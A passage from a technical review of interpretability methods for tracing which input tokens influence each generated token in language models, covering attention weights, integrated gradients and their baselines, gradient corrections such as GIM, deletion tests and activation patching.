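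The theorem's bound on logit changes also limits how much attention weights can grow. If no old token's logit changes by more than $\delta$, no old token's weight can grow by more than a factor of $e^{2\delta}$, which is 1.22 for $\delta = 0.1$ and 7.4 for $\delta = 1$. The theorem does not limit how far a weight can fall, because it does not bound the newest token's logit, which enters the denominator. Small changes can also add up over many steps.

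It is less clear how often the conditions hold. Averaged over heads, the cosine similarity of queries was about 0.80 in Llama 3.1 and 0.86 in Qwen 2.5 7B. Yang and colleagues take this as support for continuity, but two queries of equal length with a cosine of 0.80 differ by 63 percent of that length, which is not a small difference. They checked the dominant pair in one head, where it carried about 51 percent of the total.

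Yang and colleagues also argue that fast-changing queries must make attention jump, but their mathematical support for this claim is weaker. The proof gives a lower bound on the largest change in any logit, but the bound is never above zero when consecutive queries have the same length. Their experiment on a single head is more persuasive. They resampled the order of its queries slightly, which lowered the similarity of neighbouring queries from 0.99 to 0.97, and scattered spikes appeared in a previously smooth attention pattern. In that head, at least, modest changes in the query were enough to produce jumps.

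A head can also produce a jumpy trace while doing the same thing at every step. Some heads always attend a fixed distance back, for example to the previous token, so the weight on "chien" rises sharply when "chien" is the previous token and drops one step later. Yang and colleagues show that this pattern arises when both queries and keys vary slowly, since the logit then stays nearly constant as query and key move forward together. If a fast-turning pair dominates, the pattern repeats every $2\pi/\theta_m$ tokens. They produced such repeats by moving the dominant part of a Qwen 2.5 key to faster pairs. For pair 5 the formula gives an interval of about 18 tokens, so a word could regain attention at regular intervals for purely positional reasons. Plotting weights by distance instead of by token reveals heads that attend a fixed distance back, but it doesn't help with retrieval heads, which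 fetch relevant information from anywhere in the context and whose attention normally jumps around.

### How long tokens stay important

Much of the evidence on longer stretches of text comes from engineers trying to save memory. The KV cache grows with every token, so they try to discard entries the model will not need again. *Scissorhands* (2023) proposed that significant tokens tend to stay significant, and explained this with an analysis of a simplified one-layer, one-head model.

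Later work found a less steady pattern in models that write out long reasoning. *LazyEviction* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tracked individual tokens step by step and found that they lost attention and later regained it. It counted a token as active whenever its attention weight exceeded a threshold, such as 0.0001, and recorded the longest gap between each token's active steps. More than 90 percent of tokens had a gap longer than one step. For a Qwen model whose answers to competition maths problems reached 8,000 tokens, the longest gap was under 175 steps for 80 percent of tokens.

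In a text of 8,000 tokens, an even spread of attention would give each token 0.000125, so a token can go inactive and return without ever receiving a noticeable share. The 90 percent figure is therefore weaker evidence that returning tokens matter than the effect on accuracy. On school-level maths problems, a Llama-based reasoning model scored 74.7 percent with its full cache. With half the cache discarded, it scored 72.7 percent under a rule that protects tokens likely to return, and 62.2 percent under an older method, H2O.

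*Random Attention* (2026) explains that H2O ranks tokens by the total attention they have received since entering the cache. A sudden jump in attention barely changes this running total. For example, a token with a weight of 0.01 at each of 1,000 steps has a total of 10, and a sudden weight of 0.5 raises that by only 5 percent.

*Make Each Token Count* (2026) instead describes importance as local, fading quickly once the model moves to another subproblem or topic. This conflicts with Zhang and colleagues partly because the definitions differ. The paper counts a token as alive at horizon $L$ if any query selects it at least $L$ positions after it appeared, so a token that lies idle for 170 steps and is then selected again counts as alive throughout. Survival times and gaps don't measure how large each change was.

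Direct comparisons of single steps are rarer. In the computer security paper *SparLeak*, Chen, Du and colleagues (2026) examined sparse attention, which saves computation by using only the context tokens that seem important. They plotted which prompt tokens Llama 3 8B selected at individual steps. The selections differed clearly between "his" and "health", and visibly even between "health" and "healthy". This fits the expectation that attention changes with the token the model produces, but the plots illustrate only one model and one prompt. The preceding text differed too, so the plots can't separate the token's effect from its context's. Each prompt token is also either selected or not, so a tiny change near the cut-off looks like a complete switch.

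*Beyond the Opening* (2026) compares attention with a measured effect on the output. The experiment changed the first token of a model's reasoning, for instance from "First" to "Alright", kept the following text fixed, and measured how much the output distribution changed at each later position. In individual texts, the effect came in intermittent peaks, some of them more than 50 tokens in, so an earlier token's influence can be uneven from step to step. On average over many texts, attention to the first generated token was also higher at positions where the effect was larger, but this doesn't show that each attention peak coincided with a peak in influence.

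Other studies average attention weights before looking for patterns. *Thought Anchors* (2025) averages each head's weights over all pairs of tokens in two sentences. This helps find heads that focus on particular sentences, but it removes any jump in attention within a sentence. In *Cognitive Fatigue in Autoregressive Transformers*, Marwah, Garimella and colleagues (2026) computed attention to the prompt at every generated token, but they averaged it over the last layer's heads and reported mostly mean curves over many texts. They note that this attention can drop momentarily without any failure.

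Low attention to the prompt did worse than chance as a warning sign for repetitive output, scoring 0.307 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. The most repetitive texts tended to have more prompt attention. One possible reason is that the measure starts at the first token of the prompt, a common place for an attention sink, so it may partly track the sink instead of the instructions.

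### The dispute over attention as explanation

In 2019 researchers argued over whether attention weights explain a model's output. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) summarises the case against. Jain and Wallace (2019) found that the weights agreed poorly with other measures of importance, such as gradients, and could often be altered without changing the output much. Serrano and Smith (2019) found that a weight helped predict the effect of setting it to zero, but that gradients predicted it better. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied to Jain and Wallace that such results did not rule out an explanatory role, since attention can carry useful information without being the only possible explanation.

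If several sets of attention weights lead to the same output, the observed set is not a unique explanation of that output, but it may still be the one that produced it. Most of the early experiments used models that classify a whole text, so their results apply only loosely to text generation.

Dangal and Shakya intervened on text-generating models by adding a constant to the attention logits of articles, prepositions and punctuation marks in every head, then checked whether the models became better at predicting words from distant context. At the strongest setting, average attention to these tokens rose by 16 to 24 percent. GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B showed no effect, a larger Llama model did slightly worse, and OPT 1.3B had mixed results that cancelled out. In a separate experiment on OPT 1.3B, replacing prepositions with line breaks reduced the probability of the target word by 0.088 on average.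 Dangal and Shakya conclude that such tokens matter because of what the model has stored at their positions, not because of how much attention they receive.

That conclusion is plausible but goes further than the data. They confirmed the rise in attention only at a distance of 5 tokens, but tested behaviour at 40 to 90. They also pushed all heads in the same direction, so harm in some heads could have hidden a benefit in a few others.

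Santana and Vico (2026) report a clearer dissociation in *Relational Intervention During Functional Collapse in Large Language Models*. They gave Qwen3.5-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, a command-line tool that always failed. After repeated failures, they inserted a message and recorded whether the model gave up. They wrote one message in the first person, telling the model that the failure wasn't its fault and that it could stop. Another contained the same words in random order.

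| Message | Attention to message | Tasks abandoned (of 50) |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 4 |
| Impersonal technical notice | 0.250 | 4 |
| First-person reassurance | 0.427 | 18 |
| Same words scrambled | 0.548 | 4 |

Of the five messages tested, the scrambled one drew the most attention, but the model behaved as if there had been no message. The number of attempts before a task ended was also almost the same, at 33.3 with the scrambled message and 33.2 with none. The paper attributes the extra attention to the unusual wording.

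The sample is small. The attention figures come from only 36 tasks, and 50 tasks per condition may be too few to detect a modest effect on behaviour. The attention figures are also averages over the heads of one layer and the last 50 generated tokens. Attention to the messages could have been different in any of the model's other layers, seven of the same type and 24 that use a different form of attention. The result is still a good reason not to treat the amount of attention a passage receives as the size of its effect, but it leaves open whether a change in attention at a single token marks a change in influence.

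### Learning which heads to trust

Cohen-Wang and colleagues start from the idea that only some heads are informative. In one of their examples, a model had to name a player's shortest field goal. One head attended to the three relevant distances in the text, while two others attended to seemingly unrelated words. The plain average over heads gave its highest score to a seemingly arbitrary token.

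Their method, AT2 (Attribution with Attention), therefore learns a coefficient $\theta_{\ell h}$ for each head $h$ in each layer $\ell$. The score of a source $s$, which can be a token or a sentence, is

$$\text{score}(s) = \sum_{\ell,h} \theta_{\ell h}\, \bar{A}_{\ell h}(s)$$

where $\bar{A}_{\ell h}(s)$ is the head's total weight on the source, averaged over the generated tokens. To find the coefficients, Cohen-Wang and colleagues took 2,000 training examples and made 32 random deletions in each, hiding every source with a probability of one half. They then chose the coefficients whose scores best predicted how the probability of the model's answer changed. This costs about as much as 64,000 runs of the model, but only once. Scoring a new text afterwards takes less than half the time of a single run.

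AT2 consistently beat both averaged attention and a gradient method in two tests on three open models. One test deleted the five highest-scoring sources, and the other checked whether the scores predicted the effects of random deletions. AT2 performed about as well as methods that make many fresh deletions for every text, even on Phi-3.5-mini, a small Microsoft model for which averaged attention was quite inaccurate. Coefficients learned on general instructions worked about as well as those learned on the task itself.

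These results favour a version of Wiegreffe and Pinter's position. Attention contains information about what influenced the output, but an analyst needs deletion experiments to find out which heads hold it. The tests give AT2 some advantage, because AT2 learns from the effects of deletions and the tests measure those effects too.

The main limitation of AT2 for tracing is that it was trained and tested on attributing whole sentences. An analyst can apply the formula to one generated token at a time, but its accuracy there is unknown. Each head's coefficient is the same at every step, so a head that is informative for names but not for verbs gets a compromise value. AT2 also uses the ordinary attention weights, so a drop in the attention to a sink still inflates the contributions of the other tokens. Before interpreting a jump in AT2 scores as a change in influence, an analyst should check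 the sinks of the heads with the largest coefficients and test how deleting the source in question affects the tokens on either side of the jump.

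## Gradients and integrated gradients

Unlike attention weights, gradients depend on which output the analyst wants to explain. The analyst might choose, for example, the logit of "noir" minus the logit of "blanc". Backpropagation then computes the gradient of that difference with respect to every input embedding in a single backward pass, so a trace needs one backward pass per generated token.

### From slopes to scores

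The embedding $x_i$ of token $i$ is a list of numbers, and the gradient of the target $f$ with respect to that embedding, $\nabla_i f$, has a slope for each of them. To get one score per token, some analysts take the gradient's length, $\lVert \nabla_i f \rVert$, which measures how much the most effective small nudge to the embedding would change the target. Like an attention weight, it is never negative, so it can't show whether a token supports or opposes the target. Others use gradient times input, $x_i \cdot \nabla_i f$. This score can be positive or negative, and it estimates how far the target would fall if the embedding shrank to zero, assuming the slopes stayed constant.

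The slope rarely does stay the same. Integrated gradients (IG), which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in 2017, averages it along a straight path. The path starts at a baseline $x'$, the reference input that stands for absent information, and ends at the real input $x$:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\cdot\int_0^1 \nabla_i f\big(x' + \alpha(x-x')\big)\,d\alpha$$

The model's input is the baseline at $\alpha = 0$ and the real text at $\alpha = 1$. In between, every embedding is a mixture of the two.

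Much of IG's appeal comes from the axioms it satisfies. The most useful in practice is completeness, which means that the scores add up to the difference between the two outputs:

$$\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i = f(x) - f(x')$$

Only the sum of the scores has this property. *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation* (Cui and Fan, 2026), a paper on image models, sets each score equal to the whole difference, which is correct only for a function with one input. A second axiom, sensitivity, requires that if the input and the baseline differ in only one feature and give different outputs, that feature gets a nonzero score.

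The third, implementation invariance, requires two networks with the same output for every input to get the same scores. This is reasonable for a method that explains inputs, but it limits what an IG trace can show about mechanism. If the model switched between two circuits that compute the same function, the IG scores of the input tokens would not change.

### Saturation

Cui and Fan repeat an example from the 2017 paper that shows why plain gradients can mislead:

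$$f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so $f$ increases at the same rate as $x$ until $x = 1$ and stays constant after that. The scores below use a baseline of 0.

| $x$ | $f(x)$ | Gradient | Gradient × input | IG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 1.1 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 2.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |

Suppose the strength $x$ of some piece of evidence rises from 0.9 at one token to 1.1 at the next, and the output also rises slightly. The gradient falls from 1 to 0, which wrongly suggests that the model has stopped using the evidence, while IG rises from 0.9 to 1.0. The gradient is still correct about very small changes, since slightly raising or lowering $x$ from 1.1 would not change the output. It is misleading only when read as the evidence's contribution.

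Attention heads saturate in the same way. The slope of an attention weight $A$ with respect to its own logit is $A(1-A)$, which is 0.25 at a weight of 0.5 and about 0.01 at a weight of 0.99. This part of the gradient can therefore make a head seem to depend about 25 times less on "black" when its attention weight on that word is 0.99 than when it is 0.5.

SmoothGrad, a remedy from image classification, averages the gradient over many copies of the input with random noise added. With normally distributed noise of standard deviation 0.2, the averaged gradient in the example would be 0.69 at $x = 0.9$ and 0.31 at $x = 1.1$. The score no longer drops abruptly, but it still falls while the contribution rises.

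### Too few steps

A computer can't evaluate the integral exactly, so it averages the gradient at $m$ points along the path. With right endpoints, the approximation is

$$\mathrm{IG}_i \approx (x_i - x'_i)\cdot\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\nabla_i f\Big(x' + \tfrac{k}{m}(x-x')\Big)$$

For $x = 2$ in the example, five steps give the points 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2.0, where the slopes are 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0. Multiplying their average, 0.4, by $x$ gives a score of 0.8. The error is detectable because completeness requires the score to equal $f(2) - f(0)$, which is 1. With 101 steps, the score is 0.99.

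An error of this kind can produce a jump on its own. With the same five steps, $x = 1.24$ gets a score of 0.992, because four of the five points lie below 1. At $x = 1.26$, the fourth point lies above 1, where the function is flat, and the score drops to 0.756. The true value is 1 in both cases. An analyst should therefore compare the sum of the scores with $f(x) - f(x')$ at every generated token, since enough steps for one token may be too few for the next.

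Passing this check is necessary but not sufficient, because errors for different tokens can cancel in the sum, and even a perfect sum is no evidence that the baseline or the path was a sensible choice.

### The choice of baseline

In the example, $x = 2$ gets a score of 1 with a baseline of 0 and a score of 0 with a baseline of 1. Both scores satisfy completeness, but the first measures the change in output from $x = 0$ and the second measures the change from $x = 1$.

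For language models, analysts have used zero vectors, padding tokens, spaces and mask tokens as baselines. Each choice affects the scores. Because of the factor $x_i - x'_i$, a token identical to the baseline always scores zero, even if it influences the model's output. For example, if the baseline is a sequence of spaces, any space token in the prompt scores zero.

Cui and Fan argue for an all-zero baseline in image models, where zero pixels make a black image. This reasoning doesn't apply to text, since a zero vector is not the embedding of any word. They also found that DETR, an object detector, still produced boxes and class scores when given a black image. Similarly, a language model given only zero vectors still assigns every token a logit, and IG explains the difference between that output and the output for the actual input.

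Because the scores add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, a trace can change when only the baseline's output changes, which can happen as the baseline grows with the text. Suppose the logit difference on the real text is 3.0 at two neighbouring tokens, but the baseline's logit difference is 0.0 at the first and 2.0 at the second, where the sequence is one position longer. The sum of the scores then drops from 3.0 to 1.0, although the model's output on the real text stayed the same. Such changes are more likely when the target token differs at each step, because the baseline's output then also refers to a different token each time. Plotting $f(x)$ and $f(x')$ separately shows which of them changed.

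### Inputs the model never saw

The point halfway between a zero vector and the embedding of "black" doesn't correspond to any word. Nearly all of the path used by integrated gradients consists of such points, and the model wasn't trained on them, so its responses to them may not be meaningful.

In *Jacobian Scopes*, Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026) examined which words led Llama 3.2 1B to predict that a person was a "liberal". The length of the plain gradient highlighted "Columbia", but IG gave disproportionate credit to the first few tokens of the text. They then plotted the gradients at separate values of $\alpha$ along the path. Around $\alpha = 0.01$, where the input is almost blank, nearly all the attribution fell on the earliest positions and declined roughly exponentially after them. Liu and colleagues link this pattern to attention sinks. At intermediate values, function words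 such as "and" often scored highest. The pattern resembled that of the plain gradient only near $\alpha = 1$.

The gradients near the blank end were also large, so they dominated the average. Layer normalisation is probably part of the reason, because it rescales the residual stream to a standard size. Shrinking an embedding to 5 percent of its length therefore barely changes the normalised result, but adding a small change of fixed size to the shrunken embedding has about 20 times its usual effect.

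Liu and colleagues judged "Columbia" to be the right answer, and one sentence isn't enough to establish whether IG is unreliable. The plots are still useful as a diagnostic. A constant excess on early tokens would raise their traces without making them jump. If a jump appears, the analyst can split the integral into ranges of $\alpha$ to see where it comes from. A jump that arises entirely below $\alpha = 0.1$ reflects how the model responds to a nearly blank input.

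In 2021, Sanyal and Ren proposed a version of IG that adapts the path to the discrete set of word embeddings. This brings the individual points closer to real words, but the words together still may not form a sentence.

### Paths along which the gradient vanishes

IG can also return zero for inputs that matter nearby. Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, give this counterexample:

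$$f(x_1, x_2) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 2)$$

The input is $(0, 0)$ and the baseline is $(-1, -1)$. The quantity inside the ReLU is $-4 + 2\alpha$, which is negative along the whole path. The gradient is therefore zero at every point on the path, and both coordinates score zero. Yet changing the input to $(2.1, 0)$ would raise the output to 0.1.

IG satisfies completeness in this example, although Pramanik and colleagues present it as a failure of the method. The function is zero at both ends of the path, so there is no difference to divide between the inputs. IG correctly attributes no change in the output to either input, but its attributions don't show whether some other change to the input would have mattered.

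Redundant evidence is a bigger problem for tracing. Suppose the output is the larger of two inputs, $f = \max(x_1, x_2)$, and the baseline is $(0, 0)$. At $(1.01, 1.00)$, the first input is larger along the whole path, so it gets 1.01 and the second gets 0. At $(0.99, 1.00)$, the first gets 0 and the second gets 1.00. All the credit moves from one input to the other although the output changes by only 0.01, and completeness holds in both cases. The same could happen with two words in a text that carry the same information.

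HETA, the method that Pramanik and colleagues propose, combines three quantities for each token:

$$\mathrm{score}_i = M_i\,(\beta S_i + \gamma D_i)$$

$M_i$ is the token's share of the attention that reaches the target position, weighted by the length of its value vectors. $S_i$ measures how quickly the slopes change when the token's embedding changes (the curvature). $D_i$ measures how much the model's output distributions with and without the token differ (the Kullback–Leibler divergence). In the experiments, $S_i$ and $D_i$ have equal weights, $\beta = \gamma = 0.5$.

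The curvature term doesn't resolve the counterexample, because a flat stretch of a ReLU has no curvature either. Only masking can reveal the influence there, and only if the mask moves the input past the bend. HETA's scores are also never negative.

Pramanik and colleagues report that HETA beats nine other methods by wide margins, but at least one set of their results can't be right as described. For these results, they subtract the total attribution in the irrelevant half of a text from the total in the relevant half. Since the scores for the whole text sum to 1, the difference can't exceed 1, yet HETA's reported values range from 4.25 to 5.10. Until someone explains the discrepancy, these results are weak grounds for choosing HETA.

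### When attention compensates for a change

Gradients can also miss redundant evidence in attention heads. Suppose a head gives weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 to three positions whose values are 1, 1 and 0, so its output is 1. If an analyst removes the first position by lowering its attention logit, the softmax moves the lost weight to the second position, which has the same value, and the output remains 1. Removing only the second position has no effect either. Removing both moves the weight to the third position, and the output falls to 0.

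This is a form of self-repair, the tendency of other parts of a model to compensate when one part is removed, which hides that part's contribution. Edin, Csordás and colleagues (2025), in *GIM*, show that it affects gradients as well as deletions. Let $A_j$ be the weight on position $j$, $e_j$ its attention logit, and $g_j$ the rate at which the target would rise with more weight on that position. Then

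$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial e_j} = A_j\Big(g_j - \sum_k A_k\, g_k\Big)$$

The bracket compares position $j$ with the weighted average of all positions. If every position the head relies on is equally useful, the bracket is zero for each of them, even when the head's output is essential. The gradient through the value vectors remains, but the gradient through the queries and keys is zero, so whatever directed the head to those positions gets no credit.

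Generated text often contains redundant information. For example, once "chien" carries the same gender information as "dog", an attention head may divide its attention between the two words, and the gradients of both attention logits may fall towards zero. The attribution score for "dog" then drops, although the model still relies on the gender information.

To see how common the problem is, Edin and colleagues selected heads where several positions contributed substantially, then removed the two largest attention logits separately and together. In Llama 3.2 1B, removing both consistently had a larger effect than the sum of the separate effects. They estimated these effects within the attention layer, without rerunning the model, so that other components couldn't compensate. The result therefore shows redundancy inside attention, but not how much it matters for the final output.

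Their correction, GIM (Gradient Interaction Modifications), leaves the model's ordinary run unchanged and alters the backward pass in three ways.

First, GIM recomputes the softmax at a temperature of 2 before taking gradients, which spreads the weights more evenly. For attention logits of 4, 4 and 0, the ordinary weights are 0.495, 0.495 and 0.009. If the usefulness values are 1, 1 and 0, the gradient for the first logit is 0.0045. At a temperature of 2, the third weight rises to 0.063, the weighted average of the usefulness values falls, and the gradient becomes 0.030 (or 0.015 if the code keeps the factor of one half from the chain rule).

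Second, GIM treats the scaling factor in layer normalisation as a constant, so that rescaling doesn't obscure a contribution. Third, it halves the gradient wherever the model multiplies two computed quantities. For the product of 3 and 4, gradient times input assigns 12 to each factor, which totals 24 although the output is 12. Halving the gradient assigns 6 to each factor, so the total matches the output.

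Edin and colleagues tested GIM on seven models and six datasets. They replaced the highest-scoring tokens with a space, one after another, and measured the average relative fall in the model's output. A larger fall means the method found tokens the model needed. These are some of the results for FEVER, a fact-checking task.

| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
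| Gradient × input | 0.03 | 0.39 | 0.46 | 0.43 |
| IG | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.50 | 0.03 |
| AttnLRP | – | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| GIM | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.51 |

GIM did best on both Llama models, but did worse than IG on Gemma and worse than AttnLRP on Qwen. Edin and colleagues chose the temperature partly on Gemma's results for this task, so GIM's score on Gemma is not an independent test.

Even without the temperature change, freezing the normalisation and halving the products substantially improved on gradient times input. Changing the temperature improved results further on most models but sometimes worsened them on Qwen 2.5 1.5B, whose gradients were about a hundred times larger than the other models'. Edin and colleagues say they can't tell whether the temperature change helps because it counteracts self-repair or for some other reason.

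Edin and colleagues compare redundant positions to two soldiers who shoot a prisoner at the same moment, each with a fatal bullet. Both are responsible, although the prisoner would have died if only one had fired. By this reasoning, GIM's correction suits someone who wants to know what contributed to an output, but predicting what would happen if a word were missing requires the small effect that GIM removes.

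### The dispute over IG in language models

Liu and colleagues conclude that IG performs poorly for language models. Their alternative is a family of three gradient scores. Let $y$ be the model's final internal vector at the position where it makes the prediction, and let $J_i = \partial y / \partial x_i$ collect the slopes of $y$ with respect to token $i$. Each score has the form

$$\lVert v^{\top} J_i \rVert$$

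and measures how far a small nudge to the token could move $y$ in a chosen direction $v$. Semantic Scope uses the direction that raises the logit of one token, which makes it the plain gradient length for that logit. Fisher Scope uses the direction in which a small movement changes the whole output distribution the most. Temperature Scope uses the direction of $y$ itself, which controls how sharply peaked the distribution is.

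Fisher Scope and Temperature Scope need no target token, but the direction each one uses still changes from step to step because the model's internal vector does. Fisher Scope also leaves out a factor for how strongly the distribution responds along its direction. This factor is the same for all input tokens at one step, so omitting it doesn't affect their ranking, but it can differ between steps. Raw Fisher scores can therefore jump between steps for that reason alone, so an analyst who compares steps should put the factor back.

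The tests covered six models and two tasks: predicting the last word of a story and the last word of a German-to-English translation. Liu and colleagues replaced the 5, 10 and 20 percent of tokens with the highest scores and recorded how far the log-probability of the correct word fell. The table shows the combined falls for the story task. The replacements were zero vectors in the first three columns and padding tokens in the last.

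| Method | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen 2.5 3B | Gemma 3 1B | Gemma 3 1B, padding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.42 | 0.63 |
| IG | 0.69 | 1.39 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| Semantic Scope | 1.16 | 1.34 | 1.64 | 0.80 |
| Fisher Scope | 1.17 | 1.41 | 1.67 | 0.80 |

IG did badly on Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 3 1B but slightly better than the plain gradient on Qwen. With zero vectors as replacements, it beat Semantic Scope in 5 of the 12 combinations of model and task, including all four with Qwen models. So the general verdict is too strong, although IG takes about 20 times as much computation, often with no benefit. Liu and colleagues also tested an unusual form of IG. They take the length of each token's vector of products instead of adding the products up, so their scores have no sign and don't satisfy completeness.

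The results for Qwen 2.5 1.5B conflict with those of Edin and colleagues, where IG scored 0.03 on fact-checking, which is close to useless. In the story task, IG was among the better methods, with a fall of 1.71 against 0.35 for a random choice. The two teams used different tasks, different ways of combining the gradients and different baselines (one used a space token, the other zero vectors). Nobody has varied these one at a time, so the cause of the conflict is unknown. But a claim that IG works or fails on a particular model means little without these details.

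The 2025 workshop paper *Integrated Gradients Provides Faithful Language Model Attributions for In-Context Learning*, by Datta, Wang and colleagues, reports that IG reliably captured the influence of individual examples in in-context learning, where a model picks up a task from worked examples in its prompt. It also reports that later examples generally scored higher, in agreement with methods that don't use gradients. If the distortion near the blank end of the path had dominated, the earliest examples should have scored highest. However, each example contains many tokens, so errors on single tokens can average out within it. The paper supports using IG to compare passages of a prompt, but it is weaker support for interpreting a jump in a single word's score.

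### Testing scores by deletion

Most evidence on both sides comes from deletion tests, which share a weakness with IG. A text with a fifth of its tokens replaced by zero vectors is as unlike the model's training data as the inputs midway along IG's path. If the log-probability of the correct word falls, the cause may be the missing information or the unusual input. Removing the tokens instead shifts all later positions and breaks the grammar.

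The choice of replacement can change how the methods compare. For Gemma 3 1B, the gap between IG and Fisher Scope in the table is large with zero vectors and vanishes with padding tokens. IG's only statistically significant win over the three Scopes, on translation with Gemma 3 4B, also disappeared with padding. IG scored 1.34 to Fisher Scope's 1.20 with zero vectors, but 0.42 to 0.46 with padding. Liu and colleagues avoided using beginning-of-text or end-of-text markers as replacements because these can act as attention sinks, but the padding token in Qwen models is also an end-of-text marker.

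Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, propose changing the model instead of the test. They work at Guide Labs, which developed Steerling-8B, a language model trained to fill in masked words. Training replaced random tokens with a mask token, so the model has often processed text with missing words. The attribution of token $i$ is the logit of the output with the token present minus the logit with the mask in its place.

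Madsen and colleagues set two conditions for a faithful attribution. The scores must predict the effect of an intervention, and the intervention must be of a kind the model was trained on. In their view, gradients generally fail the first condition because they measure the effect of tiny changes, while people usually care about the effect of removing a word. Zero vectors and random tokens fail the second condition.

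The argument is a sound reason to replace a word with the mask, but IG also uses gradients at points between the two embeddings. A trained mask gives IG a better starting point, but the model still never saw those intermediate points in training, such as the one halfway between the mask and "black". To such a model, the mask also means that a word belongs there and has to be guessed. If the rest of the text makes "black" easy to guess, masking it will have little effect, even if the model used the word when it was there. Most language models have no mask token, and the extra training needed to learn one would leave the analyst studying a slightly different model.

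Fluent counterfactuals also avoid unnatural inputs, by replacing a word with another that fits. Changing *The dog is black* to *The dog is white* leaves a normal sentence of the same form, so a fall in the logit of "noir" relative to "blanc" can't come from broken grammar. Substitution measures what the word contributed compared with one particular alternative, rather than with nothing, as deletion does. The logit difference might fall by 8 with "white" as the substitute but by only 3 with "red", since "red" supports neither candidate. Averaging over several plausible substitutes makes the result depend less on any one of them.

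The substitute should change only the information in question. Replacing "dog" with "table", for example, changes the topic as well as the noun's gender. Fluent prompts can also serve as the two ends of IG's path. Words shared by both prompts at the same positions then score zero, because $x_i - x'_i$ is zero. The points between them on the path are still unnatural inputs.

Deletion tests are also limited for traces because they usually check only whether a method ranks the input tokens correctly for a single output. A method can rank them correctly at two neighbouring output tokens even if the size of its scores jumps without a matching change in influence. The analyst can test a particular jump more directly. If IG gives "black" a score of 0.1 at one output token and 0.7 at the next, the analyst can replace "black" with several other colours, keep the rest of the text fixed, and measure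 how far the same logit difference moves at both positions. Roughly equal effects would suggest that the jump is an artefact of the method. An effect about seven times larger at the second token would confirm that the word's influence grew, but not that a different mechanism was responsible. Researchers separately check whether the scores reflect anything the model learned by running the method on a copy with randomised weights.

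Confirming that a word's influence has changed does not show which components carried it. Researchers have extended IG to the connections between components, but intervening on the components themselves is more direct.

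## Activation patching

Activation patching intervenes directly on a model's components by copying an internal activation from one run into another. This may put the model in a state it would never reach on its own, and such states cause most of the method's artefacts.

### Three runs and one score

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe three passes through the model.

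1. In the clean run, the model reads the original prompt and the analyst stores its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, it reads an altered prompt that lacks the information in question.
3. In the patched run, it reads the altered prompt again, but the analyst overwrites one activation with the stored one from the clean run.

In the translation example, the clean prompt could contain *The dog is black* and the corrupted prompt *The dog is white*. Both runs then read *Le chien est*, and the target is the logit of "noir" minus the logit of "blanc". With LD for this logit difference, the normalised effect is

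$$E = \frac{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{patched}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{clean}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

If the difference is 4 in the clean run, −4 in the corrupted run and 2 in the patched run, the effect is 6/8, or 0.75. An effect of 0 means the patch changed nothing, and an effect of 1 means it fully restored the clean result. Repeating the patched run for every attention head shows which heads matter.

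A score of 0.5 is ambiguous when the two prompts are mirror images. A patch that only destroyed the information about "white" would bring the logit difference to zero and so score 0.5, even though it supplied none about "black". With *The dog is red* as the corrupted prompt, the difference starts near zero, and only information that favours "noir" can raise it.

In a trace, the ratio exaggerates small effects when its denominator, the gap between the clean and corrupted logit differences, is close to zero. Suppose the logit difference is 0.3 in the clean run and 0.2 in the corrupted run at an early token, where the colour hardly matters. A patch that moves it by 0.1 there scores 1.0, the same as a patch that moves it by 8 at "noir". An analyst should plot the numerator and denominator separately, and omit the ratio wherever the denominator is close to zero.

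### Removing a component and restoring it

The three-run procedure above restores a component's clean activation in the corrupted run. An analyst can also remove a component from the clean run by overwriting its activation with the one from the corrupted run. The two methods can lead to opposite conclusions about the same component.

Two attention heads might each carry a signal of 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run. Either head is enough to produce the clean output if the output equals the larger of the two signals, but both are necessary if it equals the smaller.

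| Output | Clean | Corrupted | One head removed from the clean run | One head restored in the corrupted run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger signal | 1 | 0 | 1 (no effect) | 1 (full effect) |
| Smaller signal | 1 | 0 | 0 (full effect) | 0 (no effect) |

Removal tests whether the output needs the head while everything else works. Restoration tests whether the head is enough while everything else is damaged.

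Either test can produce a jump on its own. Suppose the output is the larger of two heads' signals, and both heads carry the signal at one token but only the first does at the next. The effect of removing the first head rises from 0 to 1, although that head did the same thing at both tokens. The effect of restoring it stays at 1. If the output is instead the smaller of the two signals, the effect of restoring the first head can jump in the same way when the second head begins to fire in the corrupted run too.

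The safe choice is to patch in both directions and to remove heads together when they may be redundant. If removing either head alone has no effect but removing both does, they are redundant. The 512 heads in Llama 3.2 1B form 130,816 pairs, and testing them all takes a lot of compute, so an analyst needs a shortlist first.

Removing a component's activation doesn't require a second prompt of the same form. Zero ablation replaces the activation with zeros, mean ablation with the component's average over many texts, and resample ablation with its activation on another text, often an unrelated one.

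### How the corrupted prompt shapes the result

Researchers have mainly corrupted prompts in two ways. One adds Gaussian noise to the embeddings of the key words. The other, token replacement, swaps them for similar words with the same number of tokens, such as "The Colosseum" for "The Eiffel Tower". Zhang and Nanda compared the two on models with up to 6 billion parameters.

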